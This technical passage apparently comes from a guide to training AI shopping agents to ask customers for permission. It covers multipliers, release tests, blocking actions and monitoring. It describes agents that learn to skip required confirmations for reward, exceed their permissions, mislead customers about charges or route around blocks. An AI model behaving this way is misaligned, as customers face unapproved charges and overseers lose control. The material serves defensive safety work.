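Suppose the gain from skipping a required question is still spread evenly between 0 and 1 at half the required points, but is now spread evenly between 0 and 20 at the other half, which belong to more valuable tasks. With one multiplier for both halves, λ rises to 16. The agent then asks at every point in the first half and at 80% of the points in the second, for an overall rate of exactly 90%. All the misses are on the valuable tasks, at the points where skipping gains the most.

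The dual update can't correct this, because it receives only an average. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) describes the same limitation for a constraint on how a controlled system ends an episode, where a single multiplier acts on the mean violation and carries no information about which runs violated the constraint or by how much.

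The developer fixes the imbalance by giving each half its own floor of 90% and its own multiplier, and updating each multiplier using only the points in its half.

| | Rate, ordinary tasks | Rate, valuable tasks | Multipliers | Task reward given up per required point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One floor | 100% | 80% | 16 | 3.45 |
| Two floors | 90% | 90% | 0.9 and 18 | 4.25 |

The agent asks at the same overall rate but gives up 23% more task reward, because it now asks at points where skipping the question would gain it between 16 and 18 in task reward.

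Two floors also shorten the recovery. Right after the change, the agent asks at 90% of ordinary points and 4.5% of valuable ones. With one floor, the rate at ordinary points soon reaches 100% and offsets part of the shortfall at valuable ones, so λ climbs slowly and the agent needs about 800 updates to ask at 70% of valuable points. With a separate floor for valuable points and the same step size of 0.1, it needs 290.

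Normalising reward and cost separately makes the overall rate of asking recover faster, but it doesn't fix the imbalance between ordinary and valuable tasks. If the reward advantages on valuable tasks become 20 times as large and the others don't change, the standard deviation of the whole batch grows about 14-fold. The λ needed then rises by only about a quarter, so the overall rate recovers quickly. The agent still asks at 100% of ordinary points and 80% of valuable ones.

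GRPO could behave differently because it normalises within a group of attempts at one task. If it normalises reward and cost separately, multiplying a task's reward by 20 leaves its reward advantages unchanged, so the agent has no incentive to concentrate its misses on valuable tasks. The agent also stops responding to the difference in value, which may defeat the developer's purpose in raising the reward. This follows from the formulas, but Girgis and colleagues didn't test it.

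To set separate floors, the developer has to sort required points by something visible during training, such as refund size or type of action, because the gain from skipping isn't visible. Each floor then covers a range of values, and within that range the agent can still skip asking where it gains most. In the example, it still skips at the tenth of valuable points with the largest gains. Narrower ranges reduce this but leave fewer points for each estimate. A batch with 13 required points has six or seven in each half, and at a true rate of 90% the standard error for each half is about 12 percentage points. Separate floors therefore need larger batches or less frequent updates.

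### When the agent finds more to gain by skipping

The incentive to skip questions can also grow while every reward stays the same. In the shop that sells extras, the gain from skipping a question is the value of the charge times the chance that the customer would have declined it. Suppose an agent learns that the extras it can add most easily are ones customers don't want, and the share who would decline rises from 10% to 80%. Each charge is still worth 1, but the gain from skipping rises from 0.1 to 0.8, so λ must grow eightfold to make asking the better choice.

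Normalisation gives little protection because the penalties are the same size and the spread of task reward barely changes. Gradient balancing responds only to the total length of the reward gradient, which also depends on everything else the agent is learning.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) shows how strongly training on task reward can lead an agent to exceed its permissions. It used pairs of tasks in which the work and the score were identical and only the agent's permissions differed. When permissions were restricted, the untrained model completed the task without exceeding them in 72.9% of attempts. After training on task reward, this fell to 25.0%. A model trained with a deduction for violations did so in 91.7% of attempts.

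All three models reached the minimum task goal in every attempt, so that measure does not distinguish them. The model trained with the deduction also did more authorised work than the untrained one, which suggests that an agent can respect limits without becoming less useful. However, these agents were told what they were allowed to do, and the rates measure whether they complied rather than whether they asked for permission.

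Gradual growth produces a characteristic error. If the λ needed rises by r per update, the dual update can keep pace only by measuring a shortfall every time:

ρ − q = r/η

Suppose the λ needed rises from 0.9 to 2.9 over 1,000 updates, or 0.002 per update. With a step size of 0.1, the rate stays about two percentage points below the floor throughout. A proportional term doesn't remove this shortfall, because only the running sum can keep λ rising. A developer who sees a small, steady shortfall while λ climbs can train with a slightly higher floor or use a larger step size.

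A change in the task itself can cause a sharper drop. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) trained simulated running robots that lost a limb and later regained it, with the same safety limits throughout. Violations rose at the start of each new task for every method whose violations it compared. One method combined a safety constraint with a penalty for changing weights that had mattered in earlier tasks. Its violations generally declined over the run but still rose at each change. For a shop's agent, the equivalent would be a new set of tools or a new kind of customer request.

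### Later training without the constraint

Developers often train a model in several stages, and a later stage may reward only task success. If that stage has no constraint, the agent trains under the same conditions as in the baseline run, except that it starts with a higher consultation rate.

In the earlier illustration of learning speed, the confirmation rate took about 2,250 updates to fall from 90% to 50% with a skipping gain of 0.02. If the later stage also multiplies the rewards by 20 and doesn't normalise them, the same fall takes about 112 updates. A penalty for moving away from the constrained agent limits the fall but doesn't prevent it. With the same starting rate and a skipping gain of 0.02, the earlier formula gives a long-run confirmation rate of 85% when β is 0.04 and 55% when β is 0.01.

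The experiments on persistence tested behaviours other than consulting users, and several used very small models. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), simulated learners first acquired restraint by interacting with people, then entered an environment that rewarded only task completion. At one learning rate, the probability of a violation rose from below 0.7% to 99.9% after 500 rounds, by which point the learners had encountered each situation about three or four times. At the highest learning rate, the reversal was already visible after 50 rounds, when they had encountered only about a third of the situations.

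After 3,000 rounds, a network that replayed all its earlier experience alongside the new training violated about 12% of the time in one set of situations, close to the 13% that the paper's theory predicted. Without replay, the probability of a violation reached 100% with every seed. Replay also preserved bad habits. When the task-only rounds came first, a network with full replay still violated about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds with people. An agent that learned to skip confirmations before the developer added the floor might be similarly slow to lose the habit if its old episodes stay in the training data.

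*SafeAdapt* (2026) compared three ways of updating an agent for a second task in small grid worlds, using ten seeds. After ordinary training, every run of the first task included unsafe steps. A penalty on changing important weights preserved some of the safe behaviour. Restricting the updates so that the policy stayed safe on the first task preserved all of it. In one of the two environments, all three agents did equally well on the second task, so keeping the safe behaviour did not reduce second-task performance there. All three methods reduced performance on the first task.

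A language model's behaviour can also fade during unrelated later training. In earlier work cited by *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakened refusals. The paper trained Mistral and Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions, on maths problems, or with a reward for helpfulness. Its method trains a model to keep scoring well on safety after small changes to its behaviour, and the models trained this way kept more of their safety score as fine-tuning moved them further from their starting point.

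Later training on task success may erode consultation more easily than refusal, because task reward directly favours skipping permission requests. It is safest to keep the minimum in every later stage of reinforcement learning, with λ starting at its final value from the previous stage. If a stage uses supervised examples, the developer can include conversations in which the agent asks for confirmation and the customer sometimes refuses. This is the nearest equivalent to replay, but its effect on consultation is untested.

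### A test protocol

Each test starts from the checkpoint the developer intends to release, with its final λ, and runs for as many updates as the developer plans for the next stage of training.

1. Continue with the rewards unchanged, as a control.
2. Multiply all rewards by 5 in one run and by 20 in another.
3. Multiply only the rewards for valuable tasks by 20.
4. Multiply all rewards by 0.1.
5. Remove the constraint and continue on task reward alone.
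6. Fine-tune on ordinary examples that contain no required consultation points.

The control is needed because the consultation rate may drift even when the rewards don't change. Each test also needs several seeds because runs with identical settings have differed so much. The run with smaller rewards tests whether the agent asks needless questions. In the first example, gains would shrink to between 0 and 0.1 while λ was still 0.9. The agent would ask at every required point, and λ would take 80 updates to fall to 0.1 at 0.01 per update.

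At regular checkpoints, the developer measures the consultation rate on held-out tasks, with separate rates for each range of task value and for information and permission requests. Each range needs enough required points for a reliable estimate, as in the baseline run. Checking the rate together with λ helps identify the cause of a failure.

| Held-out consultation rate | λ | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
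| Below the floor | Rising | λ is still catching up |
| Below the floor | At its cap | The cap is too low, or the agent can't reach the floor |
| Below the floor | Steady or falling, below its cap | The training signal counts some misses as questions, or the training tasks differ from the held-out ones |
| At the floor overall, below it on valuable tasks | Steady | One multiplier covers tasks with very different gains |

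The developer can separate the two causes in the second row by raising the cap. If the rate then rises, the cap was too low. If λ climbs to the new cap and the rate doesn't change, the agent probably can't recognise or reach the remaining points.

Recovery time is the number of updates until the rate returns to within, say, two points of the floor and stays there over several checkpoints. Whether recovery is fast enough depends on the length of the next stage. A recovery of 567 updates is acceptable in a run of 5,000, but a run of 80 would end before the rate recovered. If recovery takes too long, the developer can rescale λ and its step size along with the rewards, or normalise reward and cost separately, and then repeat the test.

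The last two tests have no multiplier to log, so the result is the number of updates before the consultation rate drops below the floor. The developer can use that number as a limit on how much unconstrained training the agent undergoes before the rate must be measured again.

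## Meeting the minimum in each episode and checking it before release

When a shop sets a floor of 95%, the floor applies to the average over all required points in all episodes, so the agent can meet it and still fail to ask some customers when it should. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 episodes with ten required points each and asks at 95% of those points. It then misses 500 points, and the number of customers affected depends on how the misses are spread across episodes.

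| Where the 500 misses fall | Episodes with at least one miss | What happens in those episodes |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 50 (5%) | The agent never consults the customer |
| Independently | about 401 (40%) | Mostly one or two misses |
| One per episode | 500 (50%) | One miss |

Misses tend to cluster where skipping a consultation increases reward the most, so a developer can't rely on the middle row. If misses are independent and each episode has ten required points, the share of episodes without a miss is the consultation rate to the power of ten. The agent then needs a rate of about 99.5% for 95% of episodes to have no misses. It needs 97.5% with two required points per episode and 99.9% with 50.

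### Limits on single episodes

Let N be the number of misses in an episode. The developer can limit

- the average number of misses: E[N] ≤ d
- the probability of an episode with a miss: P(N ≥ 1) ≤ ε
- the number of misses in every episode: P(N ≤ Δ) = 1

Mathematicians call a limit that holds with probability 1 "almost sure". The ordinary floor behaves like the limit on the average.

A limit on the probability of a bad episode is difficult to train on directly. Wachi and colleagues report that most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation limits the average instead, using the inequality

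P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

This holds because every episode with a miss adds at least one to the count. If the average is at most 0.05 misses per episode, no more than 5% of episodes can contain a miss, however the misses are distributed. With ten required points, this again means a rate of 99.5% per point, so allowing for dependence barely raises the required rate.

The ordinary dual update can enforce this limit, but slowly. A batch of 32 episodes has 320 required points, and an agent exactly at 99.5% misses 1.6 of them on average. One batch in five contains no misses. With a step size of 0.1, λ can fall by at most 0.0005 per update, so correcting an overshoot of 0.1 in λ takes at least 200 updates.

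The program could instead apply the penalty λ only to the first miss in each episode, which would limit the probability of a bad episode exactly. But after one miss, the constraint would give the agent no reason to ask again in that episode. A limit on the probability also doesn't account for how bad the bad episodes are, so the agent that never consults one in every 20 customers would meet a limit of 5%.

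### Counting misses as the episode goes on

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares average and almost-sure limits in a very small example. An agent repeatedly chooses to go left or right until it goes right, which ends the episode. Each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. The table compares the best policies under a damage limit of 5. The percentages follow from the probability of going left.

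| | Limit on the average | Limit on every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Goes left with probability 5/6 each time | Goes left five times, then right |
| Average reward | 5 | 5 |
| Episodes with more than 5 units of damage | 33% | 0% |
| Episodes with no damage | 17% | 0% |

The strict limit costs no reward on average, though only because reward and damage always arrive together in this example.

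To follow the strict policy, the agent has to know how much damage it has already done. If it saw only its current position, the one safe policy would be to go right immediately and earn nothing. Castellano, Min and their co-workers therefore add a running budget to the state:

K_t = Δ − damage so far

Castellano and colleagues prove that some policy that uses only the current state and this number, K_t, earns as much reward as the best policy that uses the whole history of the episode. They also define each action's minimal budget as the smallest K_t at which the agent can take the action and still be certain of staying within the limit. The agent then rules out every action whose minimal budget is larger than its current K_t.

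For consultation, K is the number of misses the agent has left. Assuming the agent can always ask, asking needs a budget of 0, and continuing without asking at a required point needs a budget of 1. So when K reaches 0, the agent must ask at every remaining required point.

Only a limit of zero protects every required point, though. The best policy in the example uses up its whole allowance in every episode. An agent allowed to miss one required point per episode could do the same, each time skipping the point it gains most from skipping. Each customer would then get one unapproved charge, probably the largest.

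To keep the count, something must also recognise the required points, both during training and while the agent is in use. Software that can do this reliably could simply stop the agent at each one.

### Penalising each violation separately

*Safe RLHF*, which introduced the cost model described earlier, limits the average cost of a language model's responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that safe responses can then make up for unsafe ones, and calls this "safety compensation".

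Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so a response earns no credit for being safer than required. In each batch, RePO trains on helpfulness alone for safe responses and on helpfulness minus λ times the cost for unsafe ones. The weight λ rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response and never falls, so the researchers cap it.

One test started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost left the number of unsafe responses high, while RePO reduced it. The table shows the paper's main comparison.

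| Starting model and method | Average cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The third row shows compensation clearly. The average cost is well within the limit, but almost a quarter of the responses are unsafe. Training with RePO also made the models slightly more helpful, while training with Safe RLHF made them less helpful.

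The cost model's figures are probably too favourable, because the same model supplied the training signal. GPT-4's figures were lower, which may partly reflect harder prompts, since it judged a different mix. It also favoured RePO by more than 20 points in both comparisons.

In theory, RePO's objective has the same solution as requiring every response to be safe. But training caps λ and uses only a sample of responses for each update, so RePO doesn't guarantee that any given response is safe, and the trained models still gave some unsafe ones.

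A consultation floor allows the same compensation between episodes. With ten required consultation points and a floor of 95%, an episode in which the agent always asks has a cost of 10 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.5, and one in which it never asks has a cost of 9.5. If the agent never asks in 5% of episodes and always asks in the rest, the average cost is exactly zero and the dual update leaves λ unchanged. Setting negative episode totals to zero before averaging raises the average to 0.475, so λ rises.

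This change applies the floor to each episode. An episode with fewer than 20 required points can meet a 95% floor only if the agent misses none of them, so a developer who wants some tolerance has to choose a lower floor. Because λ never falls, the agent may also start asking at anything that resembles a required point, so the log of needless questions matters even more than with an ordinary floor.

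### Testing the average with high confidence

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that a model must pass before release. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training starts. It trains on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a margin to the measured average cost so that the model is more likely to pass. The finished model then answers the m reserved prompts, and the program calculates an upper bound on its true average cost:

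U = average cost + t × s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution, where it is about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large sample. If U is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

The probability that the method returns a model whose average cost is over the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses. This guarantee assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that prompts can change after release, for example when users rephrase requests to get around a refusal.

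HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model in 30 runs on a small model, with δ, the allowed chance of returning an unsafe one, set at 10%. Thirty runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result only narrowly supports the guarantee. Every trained model passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. In a second experiment, with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF failed the two strictest.

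The guarantee still concerns an average. Suppose the shop's limit is 0.5 misses per episode. In 1,000 test episodes, the agent never consults the customer in 35 and always asks in the others. Its average is 0.35 misses per episode and the upper bound is about 0.45, so it passes. The developer can use the same test on any quantity measured in each episode, such as 1 if the agent never consulted the customer and 0 otherwise. If the limit on episodes without any consultation were 1%, this agent would fail.

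*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train robots so that, with high probability, the expected cost of the policy in use stays within a safety limit in every training episode. A single run can still exceed the limit, because the guarantee applies to the expected cost and not to the cost of each run.

### Paying the reward only for compliant episodes

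A developer can also withhold the task reward from any episode that breaks the limit:

reward = task reward if N ≤ α, and 0 otherwise

This makes the limit matter in each episode, but an untrained agent may almost never earn a reward. If the shop's agent has an independent 50% chance of asking at each of ten required points, it will ask at all ten in only one episode in 1,024 on average.

In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) solve this by starting with a loose limit and tightening it as the agent improves. For each task, the program picks the strictest limit under which the agent's recent attempts would still have earned an average reward of at least 0.5. This needs no extra episodes because those attempts have already been collected.

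They prove that tightening the limit gradually helps in a simple case. An agent chooses left or right H times, and only the path that always goes left meets the limit. The number of attempts the agent needs grows as 2^H if the final limit applies from the start, but as H³ if the limit is tightened gradually.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to solve maths problems within a strict length limit. A correct answer over the limit received no reward.

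| Training | Correct | Correct and within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0% |
| No length limit | 91% | 0% |
| Final limit from the start | 61% | 61% |
| Gradually tightened limit | 74% | 74% |

Both models trained towards the final limit met it in nearly every correct answer, and tightening the limit gradually preserved much of the accuracy that was lost when it was imposed abruptly. Tzannetos and colleagues guarantee that a correct answer earns no reward in training if it breaks the limit, but not that any particular answer will meet it.

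The table below applies their rule to the shop's agent, assuming ten required points, independent misses and a 90% chance of completing the task whether or not the agent asks.

| Consultation rate | Misses allowed | Episodes that earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 56% |
| 80% | 2 | 61% |
| 90% | 1 | 66% |
| 95% | 0 | 54% |

Once the limit reaches zero, an agent that misses even once loses the whole reward for the episode. In the water bottle example, it would gain 0.02 and lose about 0.9 by going on without confirmation. If the developer later multiplies the task reward by 20, both numbers grow 20-fold and asking remains the better choice. This is an advantage over the Lagrangian method, in which the multiplier would have to rise to match the larger reward.

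However, the scheme depends heavily on accurate labels. A judge that rejects 2% of real consultations would wrongly remove the reward from 18% of episodes in which the agent consulted the user at all ten required points. An agent that has exceeded its allowance also gains nothing more in that episode by asking or by finishing the task. No published experiment has applied the scheme to consultation, where recognising a violation is much harder than counting words.

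### Calibrating when the agent asks

The methods so far change the model's weights. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) also calibrates a threshold on held-out examples. In this system, a small language model answers a question and GPT-4o checks the answer. A separate policy then chooses the small model's answer, GPT-4o's answer or another round.

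The policy gives each of these actions a probability. The system follows every action whose probability reaches a threshold κ, so it can end with several answers. The method chooses κ by conformal prediction, which uses past examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. This guarantees that the set of answers contains the right one for at least, say, 90% of questions, but questions for which no sequence of actions would produce the right answer count as successes.

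On one set of questions, ordinary constrained training with a single answer reached 83%. The conformal method reached 90.2% with an average of 2.35 answers per question, and it cost 16% less in fees than calibrating a threshold only after ordinary training. The guarantee holds on average over questions, so a particular set of answers may not contain the right one.

A developer could calibrate the decision to ask in a similar way, although Si and colleagues don't study questions to a user, and an agent can't both file a return and wait for permission to file it. The agent would score each step for how likely it is to need consultation. The developer would collect 199 points where consultation is required, find the tenth-lowest score among them, and make the agent ask whenever a step scores at least that high. A new required point of the same kind would then have at most a 10 in 200, or 5%,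 chance of scoring too low to trigger a question.

To limit the share of episodes with any miss, the developer would record the lowest score at any required point in each of 199 episodes, then set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of those 199 scores. At most 5% of new episodes would then contain a miss. This method requires no further training and relies on far fewer assumptions than a limit on λ.

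The guarantee weakens if the new threshold changes the conversations. An agent that asks more gets more replies and may reach required points that the 199 episodes didn't contain. Si, Jang and their co-workers face the same problem during training and correct for it by reweighting past attempts. A lower threshold also produces more needless questions. If the scores don't separate required points well from ordinary steps, the agent may ask at almost every step.

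### Blocking an action until the user replies

For some actions, software should enforce consultation directly. The software holds the tool call, shows the customer the exact item, amount and payment method, and runs the call only after she accepts. If the agent changes the amount afterwards, it must get her approval again. Researchers call this kind of check "shielding".

A block is the right choice when three things are true:

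- The software can recognise the action from the tool call alone.
- The policy requires approval every time.
- A wrong action does much more harm than a delay.

Charging a card, deleting a customer's records and sending an email in the user's name usually qualify. The block works no matter how large the task reward becomes or how later training changes the agent. If it covers every relevant action and its code is correct, it provides the almost-sure limit of zero that training can't.

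The block's main weakness is incomplete coverage. If the shop blocks refunds but not store credit, an agent under pressure to finish may learn to issue store credit instead. Customers who see too many approval requests may also start accepting them without reading. The program, not the agent, should write the description of each action, because an agent could describe a charge misleadingly. The developer should keep the block in place during training, so that the agent learns to wait for approval instead of treating a held call as an error and trying another tool.

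The floor should cover only the points where the agent still has a choice, so blocked points shouldn't count towards it. Suppose five of ten required points have a block, which makes the rate at those points 100%. An overall floor of 95% would then let the agent miss 10% of consultations at the other five.

Many required points can't have a block, because whether the agent should ask depends on the conversation, as with the blue bottle that came only in a larger size. Some misses involve no tool call, as when the agent promises a refund to the wrong card.

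A cost model could monitor for these points while the agent is in use, but even a fairly accurate one would interrupt too often. If a conversation has 40 ordinary steps and the model wrongly flags 5% of them, it interrupts the customer twice for no reason. Training teaches the agent to tell the cases apart, so a floor remains useful for the points that rules can't describe.

### How many clean tests are enough

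A release check needs tasks that the developer hasn't used for training, choosing a checkpoint or calibrating a threshold. Rajput and Vogelstein's agent with the tightest nonzero budget stayed within it on the problems they used to pick the checkpoint, but exceeded it on the final test. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsuitable checkpoint will pass. If the developer tries five such checkpoints and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is up to 23%.

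If an agent's true consultation rate is below 95%, it has less than a 5% chance of consulting its user at all 59 of 59 independent required points, because 0.95^59 is 0.048. A test of 59 such points with no misses therefore supports a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The table shows how many independent points the developer needs for other rates and for tests with some misses.

| Rate to support | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
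|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |

The developer has to choose the number of points and how many misses to permit before the test starts. Adding points after each miss until the result looks good would make the confidence level meaningless.

The smallest test, with 59 points, also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true rate of 99% fails it 45% of the time. A 181-point test that allows up to four misses supports the same 95% claim, and the 99% agent passes it about 96% of the time.

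Points from the same episode usually aren't independent. If the developer collected 60 required points from only six episodes, the agent that never consults one customer in 20 would still ask at all 60 about 74% of the time. Taking one random point from each episode avoids this problem. Alternatively, the developer can count whole episodes. In that case, 59 episodes without a miss support the claim that at least 95% of episodes are free of misses. For an agent with ten required points per episode, that is a much stronger result than asking at 95% of required points.

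### Running the release check

The test should use the same instructions, tools and decoding settings as the released agent, including how randomly it samples words. Changing any of them calls for a new test.

As in the earlier tests, the developer should report results separately for information and permission requests and for different stakes. If large charges make up 2% of required points, a random sample of 299 would include about six of them. Asking the user all six times is weak evidence, since an agent that asks only 61% of the time would do so one time in 20. The developer therefore has to construct extra tasks with large charges, and each group needs its own 59 or 299 points.

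Some of the test users should be people. Simulated users tend to answer promptly and consistently, while a real customer may ignore a question, answer only half of it or tell the agent to stop asking. An agent that has never encountered such responses may treat them as approval. Testers can work in a copy of the shop's system that doesn't process charges. Testing with people takes more time and money than simulation, so it makes sense to use them first for the high-stakes groups and simulated users for the larger samples.

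People should also label the misses, or at least check a sample of the points where the judge found a real consultation. If the judge overlooks one miss in five, 59 points with no detected misses support a true consultation rate of only about 93.8%. Neither the RePO nor the HC-RLHF comparison used human judges, so this error could affect both.

### After training ends

The multiplier λ affects the model's weights only during training. The released agent has no λ to correct a falling rate, so if the shop adds a new tool or starts selling to a different kind of customer, the rate can drop and stay low. The release check also doesn't show how the agent will behave on tasks unlike the ones it contained.

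The developer therefore has to keep measuring. For example, the developer can have people label a random sample of real conversations each week, plus extra conversations involving large charges, and compare the rates with those from the release check. If the rate falls at some group of points, the developer can add a block where a rule is possible, or return the agent to constrained training with new tasks.

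A developer can respond more quickly if the agent has an adjustable threshold for asking. During training, Si and colleagues update their threshold after each question, based on whether the set of answers succeeded. A developer could do something similar after release, using the labelled conversations. If the target is for the agent to ask at 95% of the required points, the program might lower the threshold by 0.0095 after each miss and raise it by 0.0005 each time the agent asks at a required point. These changes balance when the agent misses 5% of the points. This works much like a dual update that continues after training, but it controls only the average, and it reacts only after some customers have not been asked a question they should have been asked.
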